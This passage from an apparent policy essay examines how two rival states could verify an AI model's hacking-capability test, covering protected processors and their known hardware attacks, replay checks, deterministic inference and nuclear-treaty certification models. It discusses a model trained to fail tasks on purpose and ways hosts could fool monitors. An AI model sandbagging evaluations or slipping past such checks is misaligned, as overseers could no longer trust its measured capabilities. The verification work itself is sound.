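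After seeing the tasks used in a few tests, the host would know what kinds of hacking the monitoring party looks for and could train its model to do badly at all of them. To keep even used tasks secret, the states need a machine whose owner can't read what it is processing.

### How a protected processor works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to be such a machine. It relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that link the matching public keys to genuine chips. Trask and colleagues explain the procedure, which in the invented agreement would go like this:

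1. The machine starts the protected area. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control.
2. Each state sends a new random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number, the hashes and a fresh public key. The random number proves that the report is not an old one.
3. Each state checks the signature and compares the hashes with those from its own reproducible build.
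4. If everything matches, the host encrypts its weights and the monitoring party encrypts its tasks, so that only this protected area can read them.
5. The program runs and releases the result. The area then shuts down, and the temporary key that encrypted its memory disappears.

The signed report and the checks on it are called *remote attestation*. Like a matching hash, attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless.

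*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on Amazon's servers. The audit code runs on the model inside a protected area of the server, which releases a single overall result. A signed statement links that result to the hashes of the model, the code and the test data, and goes into a public log. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one the auditors tested.

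The prototype was slow because its protected area could not use a graphics card. It ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, at 1.84 tokens per second, or more than six days per million tokens. The uncompressed model ran at 202 tokens per second on a graphics card. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the graphics card. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the uncompressed model scored 58.9%, so the compression needed to fit a model into the protected area could move its score across a threshold.

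Newer chips remove much of this handicap. Trask and colleagues used a protected Nvidia H100 and cite an overhead of less than 5%. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the protection now also covers several of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips working together, with encrypted links between them.

The UK AI Security Institute's 2024 trial with Anthropic and OpenMined used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, so neither side had a real secret to protect. In 2026 Trask and colleagues tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on secret AILuminate prompts about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI audits, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers, so the answers left the protected area. A host with military secrets might not allow that.

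The trial also depended heavily on trust in Google:

- AVERI could not inspect all of the code that ran the model, because replacing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much work. It accepted this.
- Outsiders could not reproduce the exact builds of the operating system, because they include private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report.

Google therefore owned the model and the data centre, and it also vouched for the machine. A rival state in AVERI's place would be asking the host to confirm its own honesty.

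### When the host owns the machine

Trask and colleagues state that their central assumption is that the protection holds unless the machine's operator and the chip's maker work together. Since 2025, researchers have shown that an operator may not need the maker's help to defeat the protection.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains two of the attacks, Battering RAM and Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*. In both, the attacker places a small device between the memory modules and their slots. The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory, but as long as the key is unchanged, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker using TEE.fail can watch for repetitions and work out secrets, including the key with which Intel's chips sign attestation reports. The equipment costs less than $1,000. With a stolen key, an attacker can run AI work outside the protected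 area and still pass Nvidia's check. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for better hardware, because manufacturers would have to make the change inside the processor.

Some attacks don't require opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their signing keys.

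If attestation reports can be forged, the state that doesn't control the machine bears most of the risk. A host that owns the machine can skew the test by running a weaker model, or no model at all, and signing a report with the expected hashes. It can also read the secret tasks. The host's weights are in no extra danger, since the machine is its own. If the monitoring party owned the machine, it could use the same attacks to steal the weights.

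Sakurai proposes certifying who guards each machine. The organisation that guards a processor signs a certificate for its unique number, and users accept reports only from processors in buildings they trust. This helps a bank that trusts its cloud provider, but the monitoring party would learn from the host's certificate only that its rival has the machine. The scheme could work between rivals if both states guarded the room and signed the certificate. Neither could then fit a device to the memory unnoticed, and a report from a machine elsewhere would carry the wrong number.

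### Who has to trust which chip maker

Guards cannot protect a state from a flaw that the manufacturer put into the chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so an agreement between the United States and China would place unequal demands on the two:

| Chips in the test machine | China is the host | The United States is the host |
|---|---|---|
| American | China must trust American companies not to have built in a way to steal its weights. The United States must trust that China cannot break the chips. | China must trust American companies not to help their government forge reports or read the tasks. |
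| Chinese | The United States must trust Chinese companies not to help their government forge reports or read the tasks. | The United States must trust Chinese companies with its weights. China must trust that the United States cannot break the chips. |

Running the test on both American and Chinese chips would make the result harder to skew, but it would also make the weights and tasks easier to steal. Schnabl and colleagues point out that if an audit runs on several makers' hardware, each party can choose which result to believe. But every machine then holds the weights and the tasks, so one broken TEE is enough to leak them.

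A host could reasonably accept its rival's chips if the machine sits behind a gate that releases only a pass rate, because a backdoor in the chip would then have almost no way to send the weights out. The gate does not protect the monitoring party from a false score, which can pass through as easily as a true one. Baker and colleagues therefore say that states still need to develop small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be difficult to make sure the host has brought the right model to a jointly trusted data centre, which is one of their fallbacks.

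## Catching skewed results by repeating runs

The monitoring party can check a score by repeating part of the computation behind it. Running the same tool on the same inputs should give the same output, so a different output means something has changed. The party does not need to know in advance how any tampering works or where it is hidden.

### A detector that failed its second test

Vavrek and colleagues tried this on the radiation detector they had tampered with. The detector resembles the one in TRIS and sends its data to a small Linux computer. The team's attack script runs when Python starts, as the LiteLLM malware did, and alters the numpy mathematics library without changing the analysis program's hash. Berkeley Lab's *Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering*, the project's web page, calls existing tampering checks outdated and easy for a motivated adversary to defeat.

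For the baseline, the team took 100 measurements of a caesium-137 source, each lasting 30 seconds. A program chose random values for the detector's amplification and pulse width, and set the computer's clock to a random time between 1 pm and 4 pm. The team then repeated the series with the same settings and compared each pair of spectra by computing

χ²/ν = (1/J) · Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ)

where pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the two counts in channel j, and J is the number of channels (1,024). If the spectra differ only by chance, the result is about 1. A channel with 400 counts the first time and 440 the second contributes 40² / 840, or 1.9.

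| Attack | What the malicious code does | Alarm limit | Alarms in 100 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | Between 2 pm and 3 pm, counts a random 10% of gamma rays twice | 2 | 38 |
| Count-based | Adds or drops gamma rays to bring the total close to an expected value | 4 | 70 |

Both attacks compensate for missing nuclear material. No material was missing during the test, so the compensation distorted the spectra. About a third of the random clock times fell within the hour when the time-based attack was active. The count-based attack was tested without changing the clock, but the unusual detector settings changed the total count and triggered the attack. In one measurement, it removed 56% of the counts.

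An untampered detector raised no alarms in the time-based trial. In the count-based trial, the team needed a higher limit, probably because the detector had drifted between the two series. One measurement from the untampered detector still exceeded that limit.

Vavrek and colleagues explain that they caught the time-based attack because the clock was one of the settings they varied. Malicious code that acted only when it recognised weapons-grade uranium or plutonium would go undetected, because a caesium source would never trigger it. Inspectors might therefore have to test with uranium and plutonium, which would be harder to arrange. The method may also be of limited use for information barriers, which typically output only one to six bits.

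The trial also made the hour of the attack easy to hit, because it drew its random times from only three hours. If inspectors drew random times from a whole week, 100 measurements would have a 45% chance of hitting a particular hour at least once, and 500 would have a 95% chance.

Inspectors who learn of a new kind of trigger after handing over the detector have no baseline for it. Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, suggest running the new settings on both the returned detector and a "golden copy" that never left the inspectors' laboratory. They tried this with three detectors from two manufacturers. Ordinary differences between detectors raised most comparisons to between 3 and 15, so a fixed limit no longer worked. An attack that double-counted half the gamma rays still stood out when they plotted the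 results against pulse width, but they had to judge this by eye.

The monitoring party can have the harness score its secret batch of stored answers thousands of times while changing the clock, the machine's name and the number of processors, none of which should affect a score. To catch a trigger that acts only on the host's own model, the states have to repeat runs of that model, but language models often give different answers to the same question.

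### Why a model's answers vary

Some of the variation comes from the model's random choice of words. The states can make those choices repeatable by fixing the seed, or remove the randomness by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the most probable token. The answers may still differ because of how computers add numbers.

Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

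- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum, 1,004, rounds to 1,000, and so does the second, so the answer is 1,000.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Real chips usually make smaller errors, but the order of addition still affects their results. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a program added the same eight numbers 10,000 times, shuffling them each time, and got 102 different sums.

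The order changes because servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example of a chip with two processing units adding four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, the chip splits the sum between the units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four requests, both units have enough to do, so one of them computes a + b + c + d in sequence. The same question can therefore get a different answer depending on how many other people sent questions at the same time.

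Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that repeated runs of a language model differ because parallel units finish in an unpredictable order. It points out that a chip repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and type of chips affect a model's answers. In reasoning models, a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

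Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

A hacking task can depend on a single command, so a small difference in the model's output could turn a success into a failure. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which repeated runs of hosted models, with settings meant to remove randomness, produced gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst scores. Without a way to control this variation, a host that had altered a result could blame rounding.

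### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab's method divides and orders each sum the same way for every batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The fixed order prevents the chip from using the fastest way to calculate each batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the method and 42 seconds with an improved version.

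Two widely used open-source inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer such a mode:

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. Users can also fix a seed for each request, so temperatures above 0 are possible.
- vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode that is still in beta. It runs on recent Nvidia chips and some AMD and Intel ones, and its developers have tested it on open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.

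vLLM also supports Huawei's Ascend chips through a separate version, and SGLang supports them through one of the options listed in its *Deterministic Inference*. Chinese and American hosts could therefore both use a deterministic mode on chips from their own country.

The slowdown can be greater for large models. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's mode cut a server's text output per second by up to 74%, so a test could take almost four times as long. This is another reason to limit tasks by tokens instead of hours.

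Their own system, CoRun, produced 15% to 324% more text per second than vLLM's repeatable mode because it doesn't need a fixed order for every batch size. It processes each prompt separately, then generates the answers in batches of exactly 256 places, filling any empty ones with dummy tokens. CoRun is less suitable when few requests run at once, because most of the places are wasted. The check for identical answers covered only 32 prompts for each of three models, with at most eight tokens per answer.

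CoRun guarantees the same answer only if the weights, chips, software and number of chips sharing the model stay the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a method that removes the dependence on the number of chips by fixing the order of addition within and between chips. To match every bit, the states would still need to use the same type of chip for the test and the repetition.

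### A replay protocol

With repeatable arithmetic, the states can check a test by *replay*: they run a recorded computation again from the same inputs and compare the outputs. In the invented agreement on hacking tasks, a replay could work as follows:

1. Before the test, the host commits to its weights by giving the monitoring party their hash. The monitoring party commits to its 500 tasks in the same way, and both states sign the manifest, which includes the settings.
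2. On the day, the two states generate the random seed together.
3. For each task, the test machine records everything the model reads and writes, the practice computer's replies and the score. It stores a hash of each record on a device that both states have sealed.
4. Only after the machine has stored all 500 hashes do the states jointly generate the random numbers that decide which records to replay.
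5. The host brings its weights and the chosen records to a separate machine that both states guard. This machine checks them against the hashes.
6. The machine repeats the chosen runs and releases only the number that do not match.

The records should be final before the host learns the selection. Otherwise, the host could alter only the results that nobody would check. The hashes should also stay in the building, because 500 of them could hold 128,000 bits of hidden data.

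A hacking task involves more than the model, so the machine should replay each part separately:

| Part | What the machine feeds it | What should match |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The task, the recorded replies of the practice computer and the seed | Every token the model wrote |
| Practice computer | The original disk image and the recorded commands | Its replies, apart from details such as the time |
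| Grader | The recorded final answer | The score |

If the machine instead reran the whole task from the start, one harmless difference, such as a different timestamp in a reply, could lead the model to act differently from then on.

Scher and Thiergart describe similar re-runs in a mutually trusted data centre, which would ideally report only whether the declared work was correct. They warn that these re-runs require access to code that a government may one day guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Checking one piece of the model at a time would expose less. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes recording and hashing the numbers that pass between blocks of a model's layers. The checker then loads a selected block into a TEE, recomputes its output and compares the result with the record.

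### Linking the test to the model in use

The commitment to the weights shows that the test and the replay used the same model, but not that the host uses this model every day. A host could commit to a weaker model from the start, and every replay would still match.

To rule this out, the monitoring party can replay samples of everyday work. Cankaya and colleagues propose devices that hash the traffic. The monitoring party can later pick some of the hashes, and the host must supply the data behind them to a secure facility for replay. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random picks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic there is. In an evaluation, the facility would use the weights whose hash the host gave before the test. If a stronger model had produced the everyday answers, many of them would not match the replayed ones.

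This check covers only data centres that have such devices, so the host could still keep its strongest model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues also list the constraint that a model in large-scale use must have a declared training history. Such a history could help show whether the host had made a weak copy for the test.

### How many results to replay

Suppose the host's model really solves 111 of the 500 tasks, but the host changes 12 successes to failures so that the tool reports 99. The monitoring party replays 50 results chosen at random. The host escapes only if all 12 altered results are among the 450 that nobody replays. The chance is 450/500 for one altered result, then 449/499 for another if the first has escaped, and so on for all 12:

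P(escape) = (450/500) × (449/499) × … × (439/489) ≈ 0.28

The chance of detection is therefore about 72%. It depends on how many results the host alters and how many the states replay:

| Results replayed | 1 altered | 5 altered | 12 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5% | 23% | 46% |
| 50 | 10% | 41% | 72% |
| 100 | 20% | 67% | 93% |
| 200 | 40% | 92% | 99.8% |

A host whose model solves exactly 100 tasks needs to alter only one result, and the states would probably miss it even if they replayed 200. They could therefore replay more results when the score is close to the threshold, and all 500 when the score is within a few tasks of it.

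The parties can also choose which runs to replay based on how they suspect the score was skewed. If a host alters results to lower the score, the altered results will be among the reported failures. Drawing all 50 replays from the 401 reported failures raises the monitoring party's chance of catching at least one of the 12 altered results to 80%. A host that suspects the tool of inflating the score would want to replay some of the 99 reported successes instead.

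One confirmed mismatch should lead to a replay of all 500 results, because the sample shows that something is wrong but not how much the score has changed. These figures assume that replays of untampered results always match. If rounding can also cause mismatches, the states need a way to distinguish it from tampering.

### Checks that tolerate small differences

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) compares the model's internal numbers instead of requiring identical text. Before a model chooses a token, its last layer produces thousands of numbers, and rounding affects the largest ones least. Every 32 tokens, TOPLOC records the 128 largest numbers and their positions in a 258-byte fingerprint. Storing all the numbers for those 32 tokens would take 262,000 bytes.

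The checker feeds the finished text through the model and compares the 128 numbers it gets with those in the fingerprint. The main test allows up to 38 of them to differ substantially in size, with further limits on smaller differences. Honest runs on different Nvidia chips and with different software had at most 28 such mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125.

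Checking is much faster than generating, because the checker can process all the tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on computers whose owners did not have to be trusted, reports that checking was up to 100 times as fast as generation. The project could also check random samples, rewarding valid work and penalising invalid work.

TOPLOC does not check how the model chose each token, which is a serious weakness for an evaluation. A host could have a weak model write a failed attempt, then run the strong model over that text to produce valid fingerprints. TOPLOC may also miss slight changes to the weights or the prompt.

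Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, close this gap by using the random seed. The model gives every possible token a score, the program adds random noise derived from the seed, and the token with the highest total wins:

total = model's score + temperature × noise

The checker uses the same seed and therefore the same noise. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the model can write one of three commands, with the following figures:

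| Command | Model's score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4.6 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| ls | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| exit | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The checker expects "cat". If the record contains "ls" instead, the gap is only 0.1, which rounding might explain, but the gap for "exit" is 4.2, which is much more suspicious. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens, capping extreme ones.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method reliably detected a model with heavily rounded weights within 300 tokens and a wrong seed within about 100 to 500, but it needed thousands of tokens to detect smaller changes. When it had to accept honest runs from different types of chip, it could not reliably detect that one model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. A variant that gave more weight to rare large gaps could reliably detect this change. The checker needs the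 model's weights, so the host would still have to bring them to the guarded machine.

A determined host might exploit the remaining tolerance. If a task uses 5 million tokens and 2% may differ, the host could choose among close alternatives up to 100,000 times. Most of these choices would not matter, but one could replace a useful command with a useless one. Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested wrong settings and simulated bugs, not a host that tries to make a model fail. Two states that have the resources for bit-for-bit replay should therefore prefer it for the test itself, and use tolerant checks for everyday traffic or where the chips differ.

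### Proving a result without revealing the weights

A *zero-knowledge proof* could avoid the need to bring the weights to another machine. The host would publish a hash-like commitment to its weights and attach to each answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. The monitoring party could check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. The monitoring party would not have to trust the host's chips, because a wrong computation would not produce a valid proof.

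Published systems from 2024 and 2025 are far too slow for this. Karvonen and colleagues cite one that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a small model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, the proof for a single hacking task of 5 million tokens would take about 420 years. A later system would have to be more than 100,000 times faster to finish it in a day.

The published times for another system, zkLLM, are 986 and 803 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues say these are the times to make a commitment and a proof, while Ong and colleagues say they are the times to make a proof and check it. Either way, the two steps together would take about 41 days for 2,000 tokens.

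These proofs also usually require rewriting the model as simple arithmetic steps. Ong and colleagues warn that this conversion reduces the model's quality. It could lower the model's score even if the proof were perfect.

| Method | Must the checker have the weights? | Main cost | What may escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-for-bit replay | Yes | Slower test, and the same type of chip twice | Altered results outside the sample |
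| TOPLOC | Yes | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and a quick check | Text that a weaker model wrote |
| DiFR's token check | Yes | A quick check, with a shared seed | Choices between close alternatives |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Many minutes per token in 2024 and 2025 systems | Nothing in the computation it covers |

### Errors that every replay repeats

A replay that matches the original run perfectly shows only that the machine ran the computation as recorded, not that the agreed test was fair. A replay under the one-hour limit that cut the host's score to 92 would give 92 again, and a misprint in a task's instructions would cause the same failures each time.

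A replay can also miss tampering if both machines contain it. A corrupt chip library that weakens the model's answers would weaken them in the same way on a second machine with that library. Bit-for-bit replay makes this more likely because it requires the same chips and software. A tolerant check could use chips from another maker, but Ong et al. and Karvonen et al. reported results only across different Nvidia chips. The states would first have to measure how much results from untampered machines differ between chip makers.

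To catch triggers in the harness, the states should combine replay with the random testing that Vavrek and colleagues used on their detector. They should keep the weights, tasks, seed and settings the same, but change everything that should not affect the results, such as the date and the machine's name. A trigger tied to the date of the test would then probably produce a mismatch. A trigger tied to the host's weights would act again during the replay, so the states would have to find it by reviewing the code.

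The replay will also exactly reproduce any weakness the host has deliberately trained into its model, such as failing hacking tasks.

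## Approving a shared tool and keeping the approval valid

Every check on the harness, from the code review to the replay, applies to one exact set of files. The two states still have to agree on when those files are ready for use, who may change them and when the approval ends. Two nuclear bodies have long made such decisions. The IAEA approves measuring equipment that it shares with the plants it inspects, and the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the test-ban treaty to enter into force, certifies stations that monitor for nuclear explosions.

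### How the IAEA approves shared equipment

Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* that plant operators and inspectors often need similar measurements. Sharing a sensor can give inspectors data they could not get with their own equipment, split the cost and reduce the staff's exposure to radiation. Tolk and Zendel also list drawbacks. Outsiders may doubt that the agency's conclusions are independent. An operator who knows exactly how a sensor performs may find it easier to defeat, and protecting the shared data may cost too much.

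If the IAEA decides to share, it follows these rules:

1. Everyone who will use the equipment joins a joint-use arrangement. Besides the IAEA, that can mean the operator, the national regulator and a regional inspectorate such as Euratom, which covers the European Union.
2. Experts look for weaknesses twice, once when the IAEA authorises the type of instrument and again in the set-up that the partners will actually use.
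3. If the equipment fails a requirement, the partners agree on extra measures to compensate.
4. The IAEA's head of safeguards, a deputy director general, has to approve the arrangement.
5. The equipment stays under IAEA seals or common seals. The operator may not open it unless the IAEA is present, even if it breaks down.
6. The IAEA approves and installs every upgrade and patch.

An evaluation tool also needs the second search for weaknesses, because a harness that was safe in both states' laboratories could still leak information through one data centre's maintenance network. The approval should therefore name the site as well as the tool. The patch rule is harder to copy. An operator can let an international agency install software on a sensor, but a host is unlikely to let a rival's technicians install it near its model weights. Requiring both states to sign every manifest would instead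 give each a veto.

The IAEA also withholds shared measurements until the operator has declared its own figures. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) explains that an operator who knew both an instrument's reading and its margin of error could keep each declaration within that margin while removing a little nuclear material at a time. The operator might also learn to predict the errors, so some readings have to stay secret until the IAEA recalibrates the instrument.

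Two states could use the same order for an AI test, with the host declaring its own estimate of the model's score before it sees the shared tool's result. Suppose the host's tests on similar hacking tasks suggest a score of 105 out of 500. Chance typically moves a single run by about nine tasks either way. If the host already knew that the tool had counted 97, it could declare 97 too, and both figures would put the model below the threshold of 100. A host that has to declare first risks giving a falsely low figure that turns out to be far from the tool's result.

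Inspectors can also use an operator's sensor without taking it over. Finch and colleagues describe a device from Sandia that engineers field-tested at Springfields, a nuclear fuel plant in England. It taps the signal as close to the operator's sensor as possible and sends the inspectorate a secure, byte-for-byte copy, without interfering with the plant's work. In a data centre, a similar tap could copy the model's answers on their way to the host's harness and send them to a sealed scoring machine. The copies would be exact, but the answers could still come from a weaker model that the host had substituted.

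Finch and colleagues cite the IAEA's experience at Rokkasho, a Japanese plant that reprocesses spent fuel. For future sharing, they favour plants that pack spent fuel for burial, because the fuel's weight and movements are unlikely to be secret. A model's solutions to hacking tasks are much more sensitive, so an AI agreement would have to start with a harder case.

### Certifying a test-ban station

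The test-ban network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete. The CTBTO had certified 293 of the stations and 14 of the laboratories by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that the CTBTO certified another station, at Palmer in Antarctica, on 5 October 2026. At least 294 stations are therefore certified, provided that none has lost its certification since the end of 2025.

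These stations resemble an AI test in one important way. A local institution operates the equipment, often on the territory of a state that the treaty is meant to restrain, and other states rely on the data. Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, in *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*, describe how Sandia prepared American stations for certification, including PS47, a seismic station at Mina, Nevada:

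1. **Requirements.** The CTBTO's manuals set minimum standards for the quality, availability and security of the data. Sandia turns them into checklists.
2. **Documents.** The operator supplies site maps, wiring diagrams, software commands, an inventory, repair procedures and much else.
3. **Component tests.** Sandia places a sensor beside a calibrated one and compares their signals. It also tests the digitizer, which turns the signal into numbers, with a known voltage and with a signal timed by GPS.
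4. **Monitored operation.** The station runs for a long period, at least three months for some types, while analysts look for outages, gaps and false spikes. Changing the configuration during this period can delay certification.
5. **Site visits.** Sandia holds a rehearsal, in which it tests how the station copes with a power failure, a reboot, the loss of GPS and a remote change of keys. After the operator has corrected any faults, a CTBTO team visits and chooses its own tests.
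6. **Findings.** The team may sort its findings into four classes: actions required before certification, strong recommendations, requests for more information, and corrections to the documents.
7. **Decision.** Once its concerns are resolved, the team makes a recommendation to a separate Certification Group, which decides.

Sandia recorded PS47's data as they arrived through the American data centre and checked their availability, status reports and signatures. The station at Palmer began sending data in March 2026, so its certification took about seven months.

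After certification, Part I of the treaty's Protocol, *The International Monitoring System and International Data Centre Functions*, still requires the host to let the organisation's staff check the equipment and to make the changes needed to meet agreed requirements. The data centre in Vienna must immediately notify those responsible if any component performs below the agreed level.

A major change leads to *revalidation*, a review of whether the station should keep its certificate. According to CTBTO, this applies to changes that significantly affect how the station responds to signals, what it can detect, or the availability or quality of its data. In *Process for International Monitoring System Waveform Technologies Stations*, Molero Alonso, Starovoyt and colleagues (2023) explain that a Configuration Management Board decides whether a change requires revalidation. After the work, engineers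 submit a standard report on noise, calibration, data transmission and security, and the Certification Group reviews it.

In 2025 the CTBTO revalidated ten stations and one separate system for detecting radioactive gases. Perez Campos, Grobbelaar and Rocco surveyed station operators and report in a poster that most stations have never needed revalidation or have needed it only once. The usual reasons were equipment reaching the end of its life and changes in a station's surroundings. A board has time to meet and examine each of these changes, but an evaluation tool with 400 outside components could need a decision every few days.

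### Signing data at the source

Somebody could still alter a certified station's data on its way to Vienna. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key signatures at all critical stations. Such signatures suit a treaty with many members because every member can check a signature without being able to forge one. If the members shared a secret key instead, any of them could use it to forge data.

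*Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the arrangement that Sandia's engineers helped to develop:

- A security token at the station generates a secret key and the matching public key.
- The station's operator sends the public key to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate linking it to that station.
- The station signs each block of data. The centre in Vienna and the member states' own centres check the signatures.
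- A revocation list identifies certificates that are no longer valid, for example after a theft.
- The centre in Vienna does not use data with a failed signature to detect explosions.
- Remote commands to the station must also carry a valid signature.

Every station needs someone to run this system. In April 2026 the CTBTO held a three-day course on generating keys and installing certificates on particular digitizers, according to its notice *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*.

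The certificate authority is a tempting target because anyone who could issue certificates alone could approve their own key and use it to sign false data. *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* (Crawford and Chadwick) describes how one organisation dealt with this. The organisation, which the paper does not name, runs a worldwide monitoring network, much like the CTBTO's, for states that distrust each other. Its certificate authority issues a certificate only after several operators have requested it. The designers considered splitting the authority's signing key mathematically among several holders, but found no practical way to do this with the signature method that many members preferred. They relied instead on procedures and on having several people present at each important step.

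Some of that network's underground detectors could not produce a standard certificate request, so observers went to the site, received the new public key from the detector, checked it and passed it on. The two states could do the same with the machine that scores the hacking tasks. Its token would generate a key while engineers from both states watched, and both states would have to approve the certificate. The machine would then sign each pass rate together with the manifest's hash and the test number, so nobody could present last year's result as this year's.

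A failed signature should lead to a repeat of the test. If it only cancelled the result, a host that expected a high score could damage the signature and avoid the consequences.

A valid signature identifies the machine that produced a number, but the number may still be wrong. In the test-ban network, analysts also check each station's signals against those from other stations, which is possible because a large explosion registers at many of them. Only one machine scores the host's model, so the states have to check its result by replay.

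### An approval sequence for an evaluation tool

The IAEA's double search for weaknesses and the CTBTO's months of monitored operation fit into one procedure. The periods below are illustrative:

| Stage | What the two states do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Submit the specification, source code, build instructions, manifest, SBOM and a list of known flaws | Both accept the package as complete |
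| Assessment, two months | Review and rebuild the tool, then try to break it, first in their laboratories and then at the data centre | Each has sent the other its findings |
| Trial, three months | Run the tool on public models with full logs, and cause faults such as power cuts, wrong clocks and crashed practice computers | No required action remains open |
| Approval | Sign the manifest, which now also names the site, the permitted use and the expiry date | The test machine accepts both signatures |
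| Expiry | Stop using the tool after 12 months, or earlier if the site or the keys change | The states approve a successor |

The CTBTO's four classes of findings would help prevent a state from blocking approval over a trifle. If the harness misreads correct answers, the states must fix it before approval. They would not have to delay approval to recommend replacing a component, request more information about an unexplained constant, or correct a wrong file name in the manual.

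The approval covers only the manifest with one exact hash, because changing a single character in software may reverse the rule for what counts as a correct answer. A test-ban station, by contrast, can keep its certificate after receiving a new cable, because engineers can judge whether the cable affects the measurements.

An expiry date matters more for software than for a seismometer. A program can become unsafe without changing, because somebody discovers a flaw that was there from the start. New AI models may also need more time or tokens than the old settings allow. If an approval lasts 12 months and assessment and trial take five, the states would have to begin the next approval no later than the seventh month.

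### When every patch voids the approval

A patch changes at least one file and therefore the hash, so the old approval does not cover the repaired tool. This problem was worse than usual in 2026, which brought a record number of newly found software flaws.

If each of the harness's 400 components has one newly reported flaw every two years, the harness will have 200 a year, or one every 44 hours. About 50 would appear during the three-month trial. If each patch restarted the trial, the states would never finish it. If they instead froze the tool for a year, it would have about 200 publicly known flaws by the end.

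The nuclear bodies can move more slowly. In 2025 the CTBTO fixed bugs in its standard station software but installed the new release only on newly deployed computers, after validating it. The IAEA can also hide some weaknesses until it has repaired them. For example, it may keep a report of a failed backup battery confidential, because an adversary who saw it would know when to cut the main power. Two states with the same SBOM can't hide a flaw in a public component from each other, since both can look it up.

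They have three ways to deal with a new flaw:

| Response | Suitable for | Delay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recertification | Changes to the harness core, grader, tasks, settings or network | About five months | Tests stop, or continue with a known flaw |
| Fast track | A short repair to one outside component | About a week | Somebody hides a trigger in an urgent repair |
| Isolation, with the repair at the next renewal | Flaws that no attacker can reach during a test | None | The states misjudge what an attacker can reach |

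Many flaws are less urgent to fix when the test machine has no internet connection, because they can be exploited only over the internet. A flaw in code that reads images does not matter if the harness has no images to read, although the states should then ask why the harness includes that code.

The host's model is an exception, because its answers have to enter the tool. In the invented agreement, those answers pass through httpx, httpcore and h11. A host that read about a flaw in h11 could send a specially formed message from the model's side to try to take over the program that receives it. Flaws on the path from the model's answers to the score are therefore urgent even on a sealed machine, and so are flaws in the barriers between compartments. If one flaw in 20 falls into these groups, the states would need ten urgent repairs a year instead of 200. They could reduce the number further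 by using fewer components between the model and the score. If the states disagree about whether an attacker can reach a flaw, they should treat it as urgent.

For those ten repairs, a fast track could have these conditions:

- The repair changes only what is needed to remove the flaw. The states do not adopt a whole new version of the component, which may contain unrelated changes.
- It has no more than 500 lines and leaves the core, grader, tasks and settings alone.
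- Two reviewers from each state read every line. At 100 lines an hour, this takes each of them five hours.
- Both states rebuild the tool and get the same hash.
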